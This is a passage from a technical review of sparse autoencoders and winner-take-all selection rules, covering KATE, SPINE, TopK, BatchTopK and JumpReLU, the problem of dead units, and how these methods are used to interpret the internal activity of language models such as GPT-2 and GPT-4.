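| LCA, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

So 100 steps of inference per batch did not improve readability over a single pass. But this was not a strong test of lateral inhibition. This version of the LCA followed the gradient without a threshold that sets outputs to zero, so no output was exactly zero, and the figure of 18.6 counts only outputs above 0.00001. It also used about half as many active units as the SAE, which may explain its larger error. O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not optimised it and that poor training probably held it back.

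The multilayer encoder's high score is harder to interpret. The encoder has no step that makes active units suppress one another, although its hidden layer could learn to produce some of the same effect, and O'Neill and colleagues say the reason for its lead still needs investigation. Other researchers have preferred simple encoders because a powerful one might compute features that the language model does not use. O'Neill and colleagues consider that preference refuted by their result. But the F1 score only measures how well a description predicts when a unit is active, so a feature that the encoder computed for itself could also score well.

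Much cruder inference can also produce interpretable units. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier study of vision networks in which k-means, which picks a single winner for each input, scored higher than SAEs on measures of interpretability.

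## How did winner-take-all selection reach the interpretation of language models?

Makhzani and Frey tested their autoencoders on images, and their selection rule took a decade to reach large language models. Two text models from 2017 drew on their work, but one changed how the units competed and the other removed the competition. In 2022 and 2023, several groups trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of language models, using a penalty to limit the active units. In 2024, a team at OpenAI replaced that penalty with the rule of keeping only the largest activations.

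### A contest in which the losers contribute

Word counts are awkward data for an autoencoder because a few words appear in nearly every document. Chen and Zaki (2017), in *KATE*, trained a plain autoencoder with 20 hidden units on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of nearly 19,000 messages from 20 online discussion groups, and listed the words most strongly connected to each unit. The word stems "line", "subject" and "organ", which come from the message headers, topped all 20 lists. A k-sparse autoencoder reduced the problem, but these three stems and "white" still topped six of its lists.

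Their remedy was KATE, the "k-competitive autoencoder for text". Each hidden unit passes its score through the tanh function, which gives an activity between −1 and 1. Because activities can be negative, half of the $k$ winners are the units with the largest positive activities, and the other half are those with the most negative ones. KATE then adds the summed activity of the losers of the same sign, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to each winner's activity and sets the losers to zero.

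Chen and Zaki give an example with $k = 2$ and six units whose activities are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. The positive winner becomes $0.8 + 0.3\alpha$ and the negative winner becomes $-0.6 - 0.4\alpha$. In their experiments $\alpha$ was 6.26, which would make these values about 2.7 and −3.1. At least 70% of each winner's final activity would come from the losing units.

The transfer also lets losing units learn. In a k-sparse autoencoder they get no update, but in KATE their activity reaches the output through the winners, so the error signal reaches their weights. After training, Chen and Zaki remove the competition and use every unit's tanh activity as the code.

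Chen and Zaki compared KATE with their own implementation of the k-sparse autoencoder by training simple predictors on each model's codes. The Reuters and Wikipedia scores in the table are F1 scores that give every label equal weight, and the movie score is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictor explained.

| Task | Units | k-sparse | KATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, accuracy | 128 | 48.6% | 74.4% |
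| 20 Newsgroups, accuracy | 512 | 67.5% | 76.1% |
| Movie ratings, variation explained | 128 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Movie ratings, variation explained | 512 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Reuters news topics, F1 | 128 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Reuters news topics, F1 | 512 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia tags, F1 | 128 | 0.449 | 0.445 |
| Wikipedia tags, F1 | 512 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

KATE was well ahead on the newsgroups and the movie ratings, barely ahead on Reuters with 512 units, and slightly behind on Wikipedia. Amplifying the losers' activity explains only a little of the lead. With $\alpha = 2/k$, the total activity added to the winners equals the total removed from the losers. Accuracy on the newsgroups with 128 units was already 71.1% at that setting, and raising $\alpha$ increased it to 74.6%. The activation function mattered much more, since KATE reached only 56.8% with sigmoid units instead of tanh units. The original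 k-sparse autoencoder has no activation function apart from the selection, so its comparison with KATE reflects several differences at once.

KATE's units were also more distinct from one another. With 20 units, the typical cosine similarity between two units' weights was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the k-sparse autoencoder. One unit's word list contained "god", "christian", "jesu" and "bibl", and another combined "encrypt", "clipper" and "chip" with "govern" and "law". These lists match recognisable newsgroups, but Chen and Zaki had chosen 20 units because the collection has 20 groups.

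### Making word vectors readable

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) came closer to the later use of sparse autoencoders because its input had been learned by another model. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. People can rarely interpret a single position in the list. For example, one of the strongest positions in GloVe's list for "mathematics" also has extreme values for "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses".

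The researchers trained an autoencoder to turn the 300 numbers for each word into the activities of 1,000 units, using 15,000 common words. They called it a k-sparse autoencoder, but they took the term from Ng's lecture notes, and their network ranks nothing. Each unit's activity is its score, cut off below 0 and above 1, and two penalties keep the code sparse:

$$\sum_j \max(0,\, \bar{z}_j - 0.15)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_j z_j(x)\,\big(1 - z_j(x)\big)$$

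Here $\bar{z}_j$ is the average activity of unit $j$ over the $N$ words. The first penalty applies to units whose average exceeds 0.15. The second is zero when a unit's activity is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5, so it pushes units to be fully on or fully off.

Subramanian and colleagues added the second penalty to answer Makhzani and Frey's objection to targets for average activity. A unit with an activity of 0.15 for every word satisfies the first penalty but adds $0.15 \times 0.85 \approx 0.13$ to the second, whereas a unit that is fully active for 15% of the words adds nothing to either. The second penalty made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error. However, it does not guarantee population sparsity, because both penalties would still be zero if all 1,000 units were fully active for the same 15% of the words.

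To measure readability, the researchers took the four words that activated a unit most strongly and mixed in an intruder, a word that ranked low for that unit but high for another. Three paid workers each tried to spot the intruder, and the researchers used the majority answer. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. The researchers repeated the test for 300 units of each sparse code and for the dimensions of the original embeddings. They compared their method with an earlier form of sparse coding for word embeddings, also with 1,000 units.

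| Embedding | Original | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97% | 28.18% | 68.35% |
| word2vec | 26.08% | 41.75% | 74.83% |

People barely did better than chance on the original embeddings, and SPINE's units were far easier to interpret. Part of SPINE's lead over sparse coding may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of how well a unit's top words fit together, but ran sparse coding with the settings its inventors recommended. The test also covers only a unit's four strongest words, so it doesn't show what weaker activity means.

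Codes that were easier to interpret were not always more useful. SPINE's codes beat the original GloVe embeddings on six of seven language tasks, but beat the original word2vec embeddings on only three. With 2,000 or more units, the units became easier to interpret, but performance on the tasks dropped severely. The researchers point to the extreme case of one unit per word, which would be very easy to interpret but of little use for the tasks.

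### More features than dimensions

A language model has the same problem as a word embedding at every layer, where it computes a vector of activity for each token. In GPT-2 Small, this vector is 768 numbers long. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) summarise two findings that seemed hard to reconcile in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties from these vectors, such as a word's part of speech. But a single neuron, which is one entry of the vector, tends to respond to many unrelated things.

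In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used small artificial networks to study superposition, a possible explanation for why a single neuron can respond to several features. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Each neuron then contributes to many features, so examining neurons one at a time reveals a mixture of features.

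Two dimensions can carry five features, for example, provided that the features occur one at a time. Each feature has a direction of length one, and the directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the inner products of the activity with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1 above zero.

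Features can be confused when they occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The activity is the same as if feature 2 alone were weakly present, so no later computation on this vector can tell the two cases apart. Superposition therefore suits features that are rare enough to seldom occur together. There is also much more room for superposition in high dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of only about 0.04 in size, so a layer of GPT-2 Small could hold far more than 768 directions with little interference.

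If the hypothesis is right, the activity $x$ for a token is close to $Wz$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero. Finding the features is then the dictionary learning problem of sparse coding, applied to a network's activity instead of images. Researchers could collect activity vectors from a large amount of text, train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them, and examine the text that activates each unit.

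Training a sparse autoencoder assumes superposition and does not test it, because the autoencoder returns a few active units for a vector no matter what produced it. In the five-feature example, an autoencoder with the true dictionary and $k = 1$ would reconstruct the sum of features 1 and 3 perfectly by activating the unit for feature 2.

### The penalty came first

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported early experiments of this kind in December 2022. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, followed with larger studies in 2023. All three groups used ReLU units and an L1 penalty. In the version by Bricken and colleagues, the autoencoder computes

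$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

and training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input, and the decoder adds it back.

Each unit is active whenever its own score is positive, so units do not compete for places, and a hundred can be active for one token and five for the next. The penalty discourages activity in general, and its weight $\lambda$ sets the typical number of active units only indirectly. The method descends from sparse coding, whose L1-penalised objective it shares, and the title of the study by Bricken and colleagues includes the related term "dictionary learning". Peng and colleagues trace the penalised autoencoder to work by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng in 2011, and credit Makhzani and Frey only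 with the version that keeps the highest-scoring units.

The results made the approach popular. According to Peng and colleagues, the units of autoencoders trained on a small one-layer language model had meanings that people could state briefly, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". But the L1 penalty shrank the activities, as it does in sparse coding. Researchers also had to train several autoencoders with different values of $\lambda$ to get the number of active units they wanted.

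### OpenAI adopts the k-sparse autoencoder

Gao and colleagues dealt with both problems by returning to the rule of 2013. They state that they use a k-sparse autoencoder and cite Makhzani and Frey for it, so this line of descent is explicit. Their history of the method runs from sparse coding through penalised autoencoders to Makhzani and Frey, and includes neither KATE nor SPINE. They named the selection step TopK:

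$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ with no sparsity penalty, although they added a second loss term to keep units from dying.

The researchers trained the autoencoders on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. They took these vectors from three quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small, and from five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and a series of smaller models with the same design. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features, but avoided the very end, where the activity is mostly about the next token. Before training, they subtracted each vector's mean and scaled the result to length one.

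Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder with a copy of the decoder's weights but did not keep the two tied during training, so the encoder could learn to cancel some of the overlap between dictionary vectors.

### Does TopK only fix the shrinkage?

Their refitting experiment, which optimised the values on a frozen active set, was a test for shrinkage. If a penalty has pushed the activities down, the best values for the same units should be larger than the encoder's values. Refitting did raise the activities of the ReLU autoencoder on average. For TopK the corrections were smaller, and they went up about as much as down. (The researchers trace refitting to several older methods, among them iterative thresholding with inversion.)

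Gao and colleagues found that refitting the values to correct for shrinkage closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The rest of TopK's advantage must come from the dictionary or from the choice of active units, and the experiment does not separate them.

Other researchers had already tried to remove shrinkage in different ways. A Gated autoencoder uses one calculation to decide which units are active and another to set how strongly. ProLU keeps a unit's activity at full value if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The researchers compared these methods and plain ReLU with TopK at equal numbers of active units:

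- With 32,768 units, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU and ProLU and about as well as Gated.
- With 128 active units per token, its lead over ReLU grew as the autoencoders got larger.
- With 131,072 units on GPT-2 Small, it did best of all on a test of the model's predictions. For this test the researchers replaced the model's activity with the reconstruction, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

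The last test is more relevant to interpretation than reconstruction error, because an autoencoder can reconstruct most of a vector and still lose a small part that the model relies on. But the test scores the reconstruction as a whole, so it cannot show whether any one unit matches a feature of the model.

A further comparison did concern single units, using an automatic method to find short word patterns, with gaps for arbitrary words, that predict when a unit is active. The patterns predicted a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK units as for ReLU units, with only slightly more false alarms. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that TopK has fewer spurious activations, since it sets most weak activity to zero. That is plausible, but removing weak activity makes a unit easier to describe whether or not that activity carried information, so some of the improvement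 may come from the cut-off and not from better dictionary vectors.

### Sixteen million units on GPT-4

Controlling sparsity directly made it practical to train much larger autoencoders, because researchers no longer had to search for the right penalty at each size. Gao and colleagues trained the largest, which had 16 million units, on GPT-4's activity for 40 billion tokens, and 7% of its units ended up dead.

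They then replaced the activity of that one layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's output. The prediction loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. By this measure, the autoencoder's 16 million units still miss a good deal of what GPT-4 uses at that layer. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a measure used in earlier papers, which compares the damage from the substitution with the damage from replacing the activity with zeros. The researchers preferred to express the loss in terms of training compute because zeros harm the predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the older measure.

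More units might not recover all of it. The researchers fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of GPT-4 autoencoders with $n$ units and $k$ winners. With their coefficients and $k = 32$, it comes to roughly

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20,$$

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activity. The formula gives 0.47 for 32,768 units and 0.30 for 16 million. The constant 0.20 does not shrink as units are added, and at 16 million units it makes up two thirds of the error. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activity may contain unstructured noise or structure of another kind. If so, part of the activity is not a sum of a few feature directions, and the superposition picture describes only the remainder. A larger $k$ lowers the constant slightly in their fit.

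Larger autoencoders also need more training text, but the amount grows more slowly than the number of units, $n$. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before training leveled off grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. Doubling the number of units therefore requires about 57% more text, and with $k$ fixed, the average unit wins about 22% fewer times during training. The researchers note that this trend cannot continue forever, because each unit would eventually learn from almost no tokens. They also found that larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

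A large fraction of the units, especially in GPT-4, had no single clear meaning in a random sample of the text that activated them.

### The same rule for a different purpose

The table compares the two uses of the rule.

| | Makhzani and Frey, 2013 | Gao and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Images of digits (784 pixels) and toys | Activity vectors from GPT-2 Small (768 numbers) and GPT-4 |
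| Number of units | 1,000 for digits | Up to 16 million |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Separate, equal at the start |
| Selection rule | Keep the $k$ largest scores | Keep the $k$ largest scores, then apply a ReLU |
| Purpose | Learn features for a classifier without labels | Find the features that a language model represents |
| Test of success | Classification error | Reconstruction, the model's prediction loss, and tests of single units |

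The selection rule is almost unchanged, but the dictionary is now much larger relative to the input. Makhzani and Frey used 1.3 units per pixel, whereas an autoencoder with 32,768 units on GPT-2 Small has 43 per input dimension, so its dictionary vectors must overlap more.

The tests of features changed along with the purpose of learning them. In 2013 researchers judged features by how well they helped to recognise digits, which could be checked against labels. Nobody has labels for the features inside GPT-4. Gao and colleagues partly filled this gap with 61 classification tasks on properties that they expected a good autoencoder to represent, such as the language or sentiment of a text. For each task they found the single unit that best predicted the answer. TopK units generally did better than ReLU units, and both did far better than single entries of the residual stream. The researchers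 acknowledge that this test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. It also cannot identify units that represent nothing, because it only checks whether expected features are present.

### Sharing the winners across a batch

TopK gives every token exactly $k$ winners, however simple or complicated its activity is. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and would have preferred to fix only the average number. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) did this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activities across a batch of $n$ tokens. With the paper's batches of 4,096 tokens and $k = 32$, that makes 131,072 winners, which the tokens share unequally.

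In GPT-2 Small, some tokens had only one active unit and others had more than 80. The marker that opens each text, whose activity contains little information, had very few, whereas TopK would have used 32 units for it every time.

As with the lifetime rule, each token's code depends on the rest of its batch during training. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training by using a fixed threshold, which is the average of the smallest activity that survives in each of many batches. If the smallest surviving activities in three batches were 0.42, 0.38 and 0.40, the threshold would be 0.40. A unit is then active if its activity exceeds the threshold, so a token with activities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 has two active units whatever else is in the batch. Units therefore compete only during training, and the average number of active units can drift away from $k$ if the new text differs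 from the training text.

At equal average sparsity, BatchTopK usually reconstructed the activity of GPT-2 Small better than TopK and did less damage to the model's predictions. It also beat TopK on Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the units, but they expected them to be about as easy to understand as TopK's because the two methods are so similar.

At about the same time, *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) proposed nearly the same rule, called Mutual Choice, and described the two as closely analogous. Both works cite Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse paper for TopK. Ayonrinde presents selection as matching tokens to units under a fixed budget. TopK selects $k$ units for each token, Mutual Choice selects the highest-scoring token-unit pairs regardless of which token or unit they involve,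 and a third version, Feature Choice, selects tokens for each unit, much as the lifetime rule of 2015 did. On GPT-2 Small, Mutual Choice preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at the same sparsity.

Ayonrinde also states an assumption behind all these rankings, which is that the units with the highest scores contribute the most to the reconstruction. He adopts it because nobody knows how to compute the best matching efficiently. The assumption can fail when dictionary vectors overlap, as in the three-vector example, and ranking a whole batch does not correct this.

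### Selection without a contest

A ranking also assumes that scores are comparable between units. If one feature usually has a strength of around 5 and another of around 0.5, the first will tend to take the available places even when the second is as strong as it ever gets. JumpReLU avoids this comparison by giving each unit its own learned threshold $\theta_j$:

$$z_j = \begin{cases} s_j & \text{if } s_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

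where $s_j$ is the unit's score. For example, suppose three units have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. JumpReLU keeps the first and third, whereas TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the first and second. Active units keep their full values, so there is no shrinkage, but no unit can push another out. It is selection without winners or losers.

Gao and colleagues had tested ProLU, which uses the same function, and they note that the function goes back further under other names. The name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper on defending networks against deliberately misleading inputs. In 2024, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a version for language models that differs from ProLU in how it learns the thresholds. It penalises the number of active units directly. That number has no useful gradient because it jumps when a score crosses a threshold,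 so the method substitutes an approximate gradient near the threshold.

Bussmann and colleagues object that researchers have to train JumpReLU autoencoders with many penalty weights to reach a chosen sparsity, while TopK and BatchTopK let them set it directly. In their experiments on GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU at both reconstruction and preserving the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed better at every sparsity level, but it preserved the predictions better only with 16 active units. With 32 and 64, JumpReLU preserved them better despite its higher reconstruction error.

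In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite this comparison as a reason not to rank selection rules by reconstruction alone. In their view, the rules make different assumptions about the inputs, the geometry of the dictionary and how often features occur.

Peng and colleagues describe TopK autoencoders with single-layer encoders and decoders as a common architecture in recent work, but Google's large public collections use JumpReLU instead. The first collection, *Gemma Scope* (Google DeepMind, 2024), has more than 400 autoencoders trained on two Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million units in total. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Researchers who use these collections are therefore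 studying units that did not compete for a fixed number of places.

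## What happens to units that never win?

In a winner-take-all network only the winners learn, so a unit that loses on every input keeps the weights it started with. Each win raises the winner's score on similar inputs, from 0.70 to 0.76 in the earlier example with two units, so the loser then needs a higher score to win. Over many thousands of inputs, this can leave a large share of the units dead. Dead units still use computation at every step but contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

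Rumelhart and Zipser describe how Frank Rosenblatt ran into this loop in the 1950s, before competitive learning. He wanted a perceptron, an early neural network, to sort patterns into two classes without a teacher. His rule strengthened the active connections when the network put a pattern in the first class and weakened them when it chose the second. Eventually every pattern ended up in the same class. Whichever class started with more patterns got more of the reinforcement, and it then captured other patterns that used the same input lines. Rosenblatt solved this by limiting the growth of the weights, for example by shrinking them all by a fixed fraction before each update. Von der Malsburg's constant total had a similar effect. Such limits stop one unit from growing until it wins everything, but they do not help a unit whose weights are far from all the inputs.

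### Leaks and handicaps

Rumelhart and Zipser's first remedy, leaky learning, lets the losers learn too, but at a much lower rate than the winner. A unit that has never won drifts towards the average of all the inputs until it is the nearest unit to some of them. It then wins those inputs and learns from them at the full rate.

DeSieno objected in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988) that the leak also pulls successful units towards the overall average. For example, if 15 units win equally often and losers learn at a tenth of the winner's rate, each unit loses 14 times for every win. Its losses then have a combined weight of 1.4, against 1 for its win, so 58% of its final position comes from inputs that other units won. At a hundredth of the winner's rate, this share falls to 12%, but a stranded unit takes ten times as long to move close enough to the inputs to win.

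The second remedy gives each unit a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. This changes who wins, not who learns, and DeSieno developed it into what he called a conscience. His method holds two contests for each input $x$. The first finds the nearest unit and uses the result only to update $p_i$, a running estimate of how often unit $i$ wins. The second picks the unit that will learn, which is the one with the smallest value of

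$$\|w_i - x\|^2 - C\left(\frac{1}{N} - p_i\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of units and $C$ sets the strength of the correction. A unit with exactly its fair share of wins competes on distance alone. Frequent winners have something added to their distance and rare winners have something taken off. With DeSieno's settings, $N = 15$ and $C = 10$, a unit whose $p_i$ had fallen to zero would get a discount of 0.67 on its squared distance, when no two inputs were more than 1 apart. As the shares even out, the correction fades and the rule becomes ordinary competitive learning again.

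He tested this on random numbers between 0 and 1, with small values more common than large ones, and started every unit at 0.5. In two runs without the conscience, several units never won. In another, the units were still badly spread after 32,000 inputs, whereas 3,200 were enough to spread them well with the conscience.

The most revealing test had no inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. Without the conscience, only one unit crossed this gap, and it then won every input below 0.2. The others could not follow because they were always farther from those inputs. The average input below 0.2 is about 0.08, so a unit that settles there is within 0.12 of every input on its side, while the units above the gap are at least 0.2 away from all of them. If DeSieno made the gap by discarding inputs, about 69% of the remaining inputs were on the side with one unit. With the conscience, the gap caused no problem.

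DeSieno wanted each unit to win with probability $1/N$ because the winner's identity then carries the most information. That is a sensible goal for dividing up a range of numbers, which has no features to find. Equal win rates are a stronger assumption when each unit is supposed to represent a feature, because some features may be more common than others.

### A late start for the competition, or a different ranking

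Makhzani and Frey saw the same loop in their k-sparse autoencoder when $k$ was small, such as 15 on MNIST. In the first few passes through the data, the network assigned units to groups of digits, much as k-means would, and afterwards it kept selecting and reinforcing those units. To prevent this, they started at $k = 100$ and lowered it in equal steps to 15 over the first half of training. In a network of 1,000 units, the average unit would win one image in ten at the start and one in 67 at the end. This gives every unit a chance to learn something before the competition becomes severe. But the schedule only affects the start of the loop, and nothing brings back a unit that stops winning after $k$ has fallen.

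Their 2015 lifetime rule addresses the cause more directly. It ranks each unit's activities only against that unit's own activities on other inputs, so a stronger unit cannot take its place. Makhzani and Frey say that no schedule is necessary because "all the hidden units get updated upon visiting every mini-batch", however strict the limit.

A unit can still stop learning even though the network keeps each unit's largest 5% of activations in every batch, because the encoder ends in ReLU units. Suppose a unit's score before the ReLU is negative for all 100 images in a batch. Its output is then zero for every image, so the five activations the rule keeps are all zero. The update to the unit's dictionary vector is proportional to its activity, so it is zero too. The unit's encoder weights get no error signal either, because the ReLU is flat below zero. The unit stays dead unless a later batch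 contains an image that activates it or changes in the earlier encoder layers raise its score above zero.

The claim would hold for the linear units of the k-sparse autoencoder, where the five largest scores are normally non-zero even if they are negative. It is also much safer for the convolutional network, because a filter applied at 784 positions in each of 100 images has 78,400 chances to produce a positive score. So the lifetime rule keeps a unit from dying when other units are stronger, but the unit can still die if its own scores all fall below zero.

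### Reviving units in language-model autoencoders

Units in the first autoencoders for language models could die even without any ranking. The L1 penalty pushes down the activity of every active unit. Once a ReLU unit's score is negative for all inputs, neither the penalty nor the reconstruction error can change it.

Bricken and colleagues (2023) treated a unit as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens. They resampled dead units, giving them new weights partway through training, aimed at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. This breaks the loop by giving these units a better starting position. Gao and colleagues resampled their own ReLU autoencoders four times during training, and few units were dead at the end.

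The original loop returns in TopK autoencoders and gets worse with size. In an autoencoder with 2 million units trained on GPT-2 Small with $k = 32$, the average unit wins on about one token in 65,000. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the units died without countermeasures. They credit two changes with most of the reduction in dead units.

One is the initialisation, in which the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. A plausible reason why this helps comes from the update rule. Suppose that a unit with a dictionary vector $w$ of length one is the only winner for an input $x$, with activity $z$. Whether training raises or lowers its score depends on the sign of

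$$w \cdot (x - zw) = w \cdot x - z.$$

If the encoder and decoder start in unrelated random directions, $w \cdot x$ is close to zero and the result is about $-z$. Training therefore lowers the unit's score as soon as it wins, because its dictionary vector doesn't help reconstruct the inputs that activate it. If the two directions match and the encoder is scaled suitably, $z$ is about $w \cdot x$ and training doesn't lower the score.

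The other change is an auxiliary loss. The network flags units that have been inactive for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. It takes the error that the ordinary winners leave, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and lets the flagged units with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct it. If $\hat{e}$ is their reconstruction, the full loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

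with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. In effect, the dead units have a contest of their own, from which the live units are absent. They get an error signal again, and it points them towards whatever the live units are missing. This adds only about 10% to the computation.

With both changes, 7% of the units in the 16-million-unit autoencoder for GPT-4 were dead, leaving about 15 million live. Gao and colleagues contrast this with a 34-million-unit autoencoder that Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024, which had about 12 million live units. But the two groups studied different language models and trained in different ways, so the experiments on GPT-2 Small are better evidence that the changes reduce the number of dead units.

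Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction was substantially worse when many units were dead. This counts against the view that dead units merely show that the dictionary is larger than the data require. The dead units could have improved reconstruction if training had led them to learn useful features.

The auxiliary loss also builds in an assumption about how rare a feature can be. Suppose a unit has correctly learned a feature that occurs once in 20 million tokens. The feature has about a 61% chance of not occurring in any given stretch of 10 million tokens. If it doesn't occur, the training algorithm would flag the unit as dead and start training it on something else. Gao and colleagues note that one activation in 10 million tokens is in some sense the minimum frequency in their autoencoders, although the small weight on the auxiliary loss may allow lower ones.

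### A quota for every unit

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice autoencoder is designed to rule out dead units. It keeps each unit active for the $m$ tokens in a batch on which it scores highest. If $m$ is the same for all units, this is the lifetime rule from Makhzani and Frey's 2015 winner-take-all paper. Ayonrinde seems to have arrived at it independently, since he does not cite that paper and bases his method on mixture-of-experts networks, in which some routing schemes assign each subnetwork the tokens that score highest for it.

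He trained on the activity of layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 to 24,576 units, of which 0.8% were active on average. He reports no dead units with Feature Choice. But at about 6,000 units he also reports 0% for TopK, compared with 9.0% for a standard ReLU autoencoder and 5.1% for one with resampling. He also used Feature Choice only in the second phase of training, after a first phase with the Mutual Choice rule and two auxiliary losses, one of them Gao and colleagues' loss for dead units. The result therefore does not show that the quota alone prevents dead units.

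The same table lists 0% for Feature Choice autoencoders with 16 million and 34 million units, far larger than any in the set-up that Ayonrinde describes. At those sizes and normal sparsity, not every unit can be active in every batch. With $k = 32$ and Gao and colleagues' usual batch of 131,072 tokens, there are only about 4.2 million activations for 16 million units. But every unit could still be active at least once in 10 million tokens, since the average unit would have 20 activations over that span. Ayonrinde recommends batches large enough for each unit to be active every few batches.

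Under this rule, the absence of dead units is also no longer a sign that every unit has learned something, because a quota keeps a unit active even if its weights are random. It is better evidence in a TopK autoencoder, where a unit stays alive only if it sometimes scores higher than most of the others.

### How common should a feature be?

Equal quotas fit some data better than others. MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, and its strokes are all fairly common, so a limit of 5% per unit is not unreasonable. The same limit suits language less well. One of the most active units in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 Small autoencoders responds to repetitive text and is active for about 20% of tokens.

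Under equal quotas with 0.8% of units active, each unit is active on about 12 tokens in Ayonrinde's batches of 1,536. A feature present in 20% of tokens occurs about 307 times per batch, so it would have to be split across about 25 units. A feature present in one token in 100,000 would occur about once in 65 batches, but its unit would still have to be active on 12 tokens in every batch, so nearly all of the unit's activity would be unrelated to the feature.

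Ayonrinde therefore gives the units unequal quotas. He counted how often each unit was active in public autoencoders from Gao and colleagues, sorted the units from most to least used, and found that the counts follow a Zipf curve, the pattern long known from word frequencies. The quota of the unit at rank $i$ is

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}},$$

with $\alpha$ about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8 for GPT-2 Small. The top unit is then active about 14 times as often as the 100th and 129 times as often as the 1,000th. The curve fits the counts closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.982 (1 would be a perfect fit). Autoencoders with these quotas preserved the model's predictions better than ones with equal quotas, by more than 10% on his measure.

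This is good evidence against equal quotas. It is weaker evidence that a language model's features follow a Zipf curve, because the counts describe units that an autoencoder had already learned. Ayonrinde suggests that units which win early get more training and so become useful for more tokens, the same feedback loop that kills other units. If he is right, the curve may partly result from which units won early. Before training, when the units could not yet have learned any features, their use already followed the curve up to about rank 3,000. After training, it did so up to about rank 24,000.

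The rarest units are active less often than a Zipf curve predicts, and Ayonrinde takes this as a sign that training has neglected them. He calls a unit "dying" if it is among the least-used quarter and is active less than 60% as often as predicted, and he adds an auxiliary loss that trains dying units on the remaining error before they are completely dead. But Gao and colleagues describe the logarithm of their units' frequency as roughly normally distributed, and such a distribution can look like a Zipf curve over a wide middle range and then fall below it at the rare end. If that description applies here, some of the "dying" units may simply be rare, and the extra loss would push them to be active more often than their features occur.

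### Has a revived unit learned anything real?

A revived unit can reduce the error without representing a feature. The auxiliary loss trains dead units to reconstruct what the live units could not, and some of that remainder may be the unstructured noise that Gao and colleagues suspect. A unit that fits noise in the training data still counts as alive if it is active at least once in 10 million tokens.

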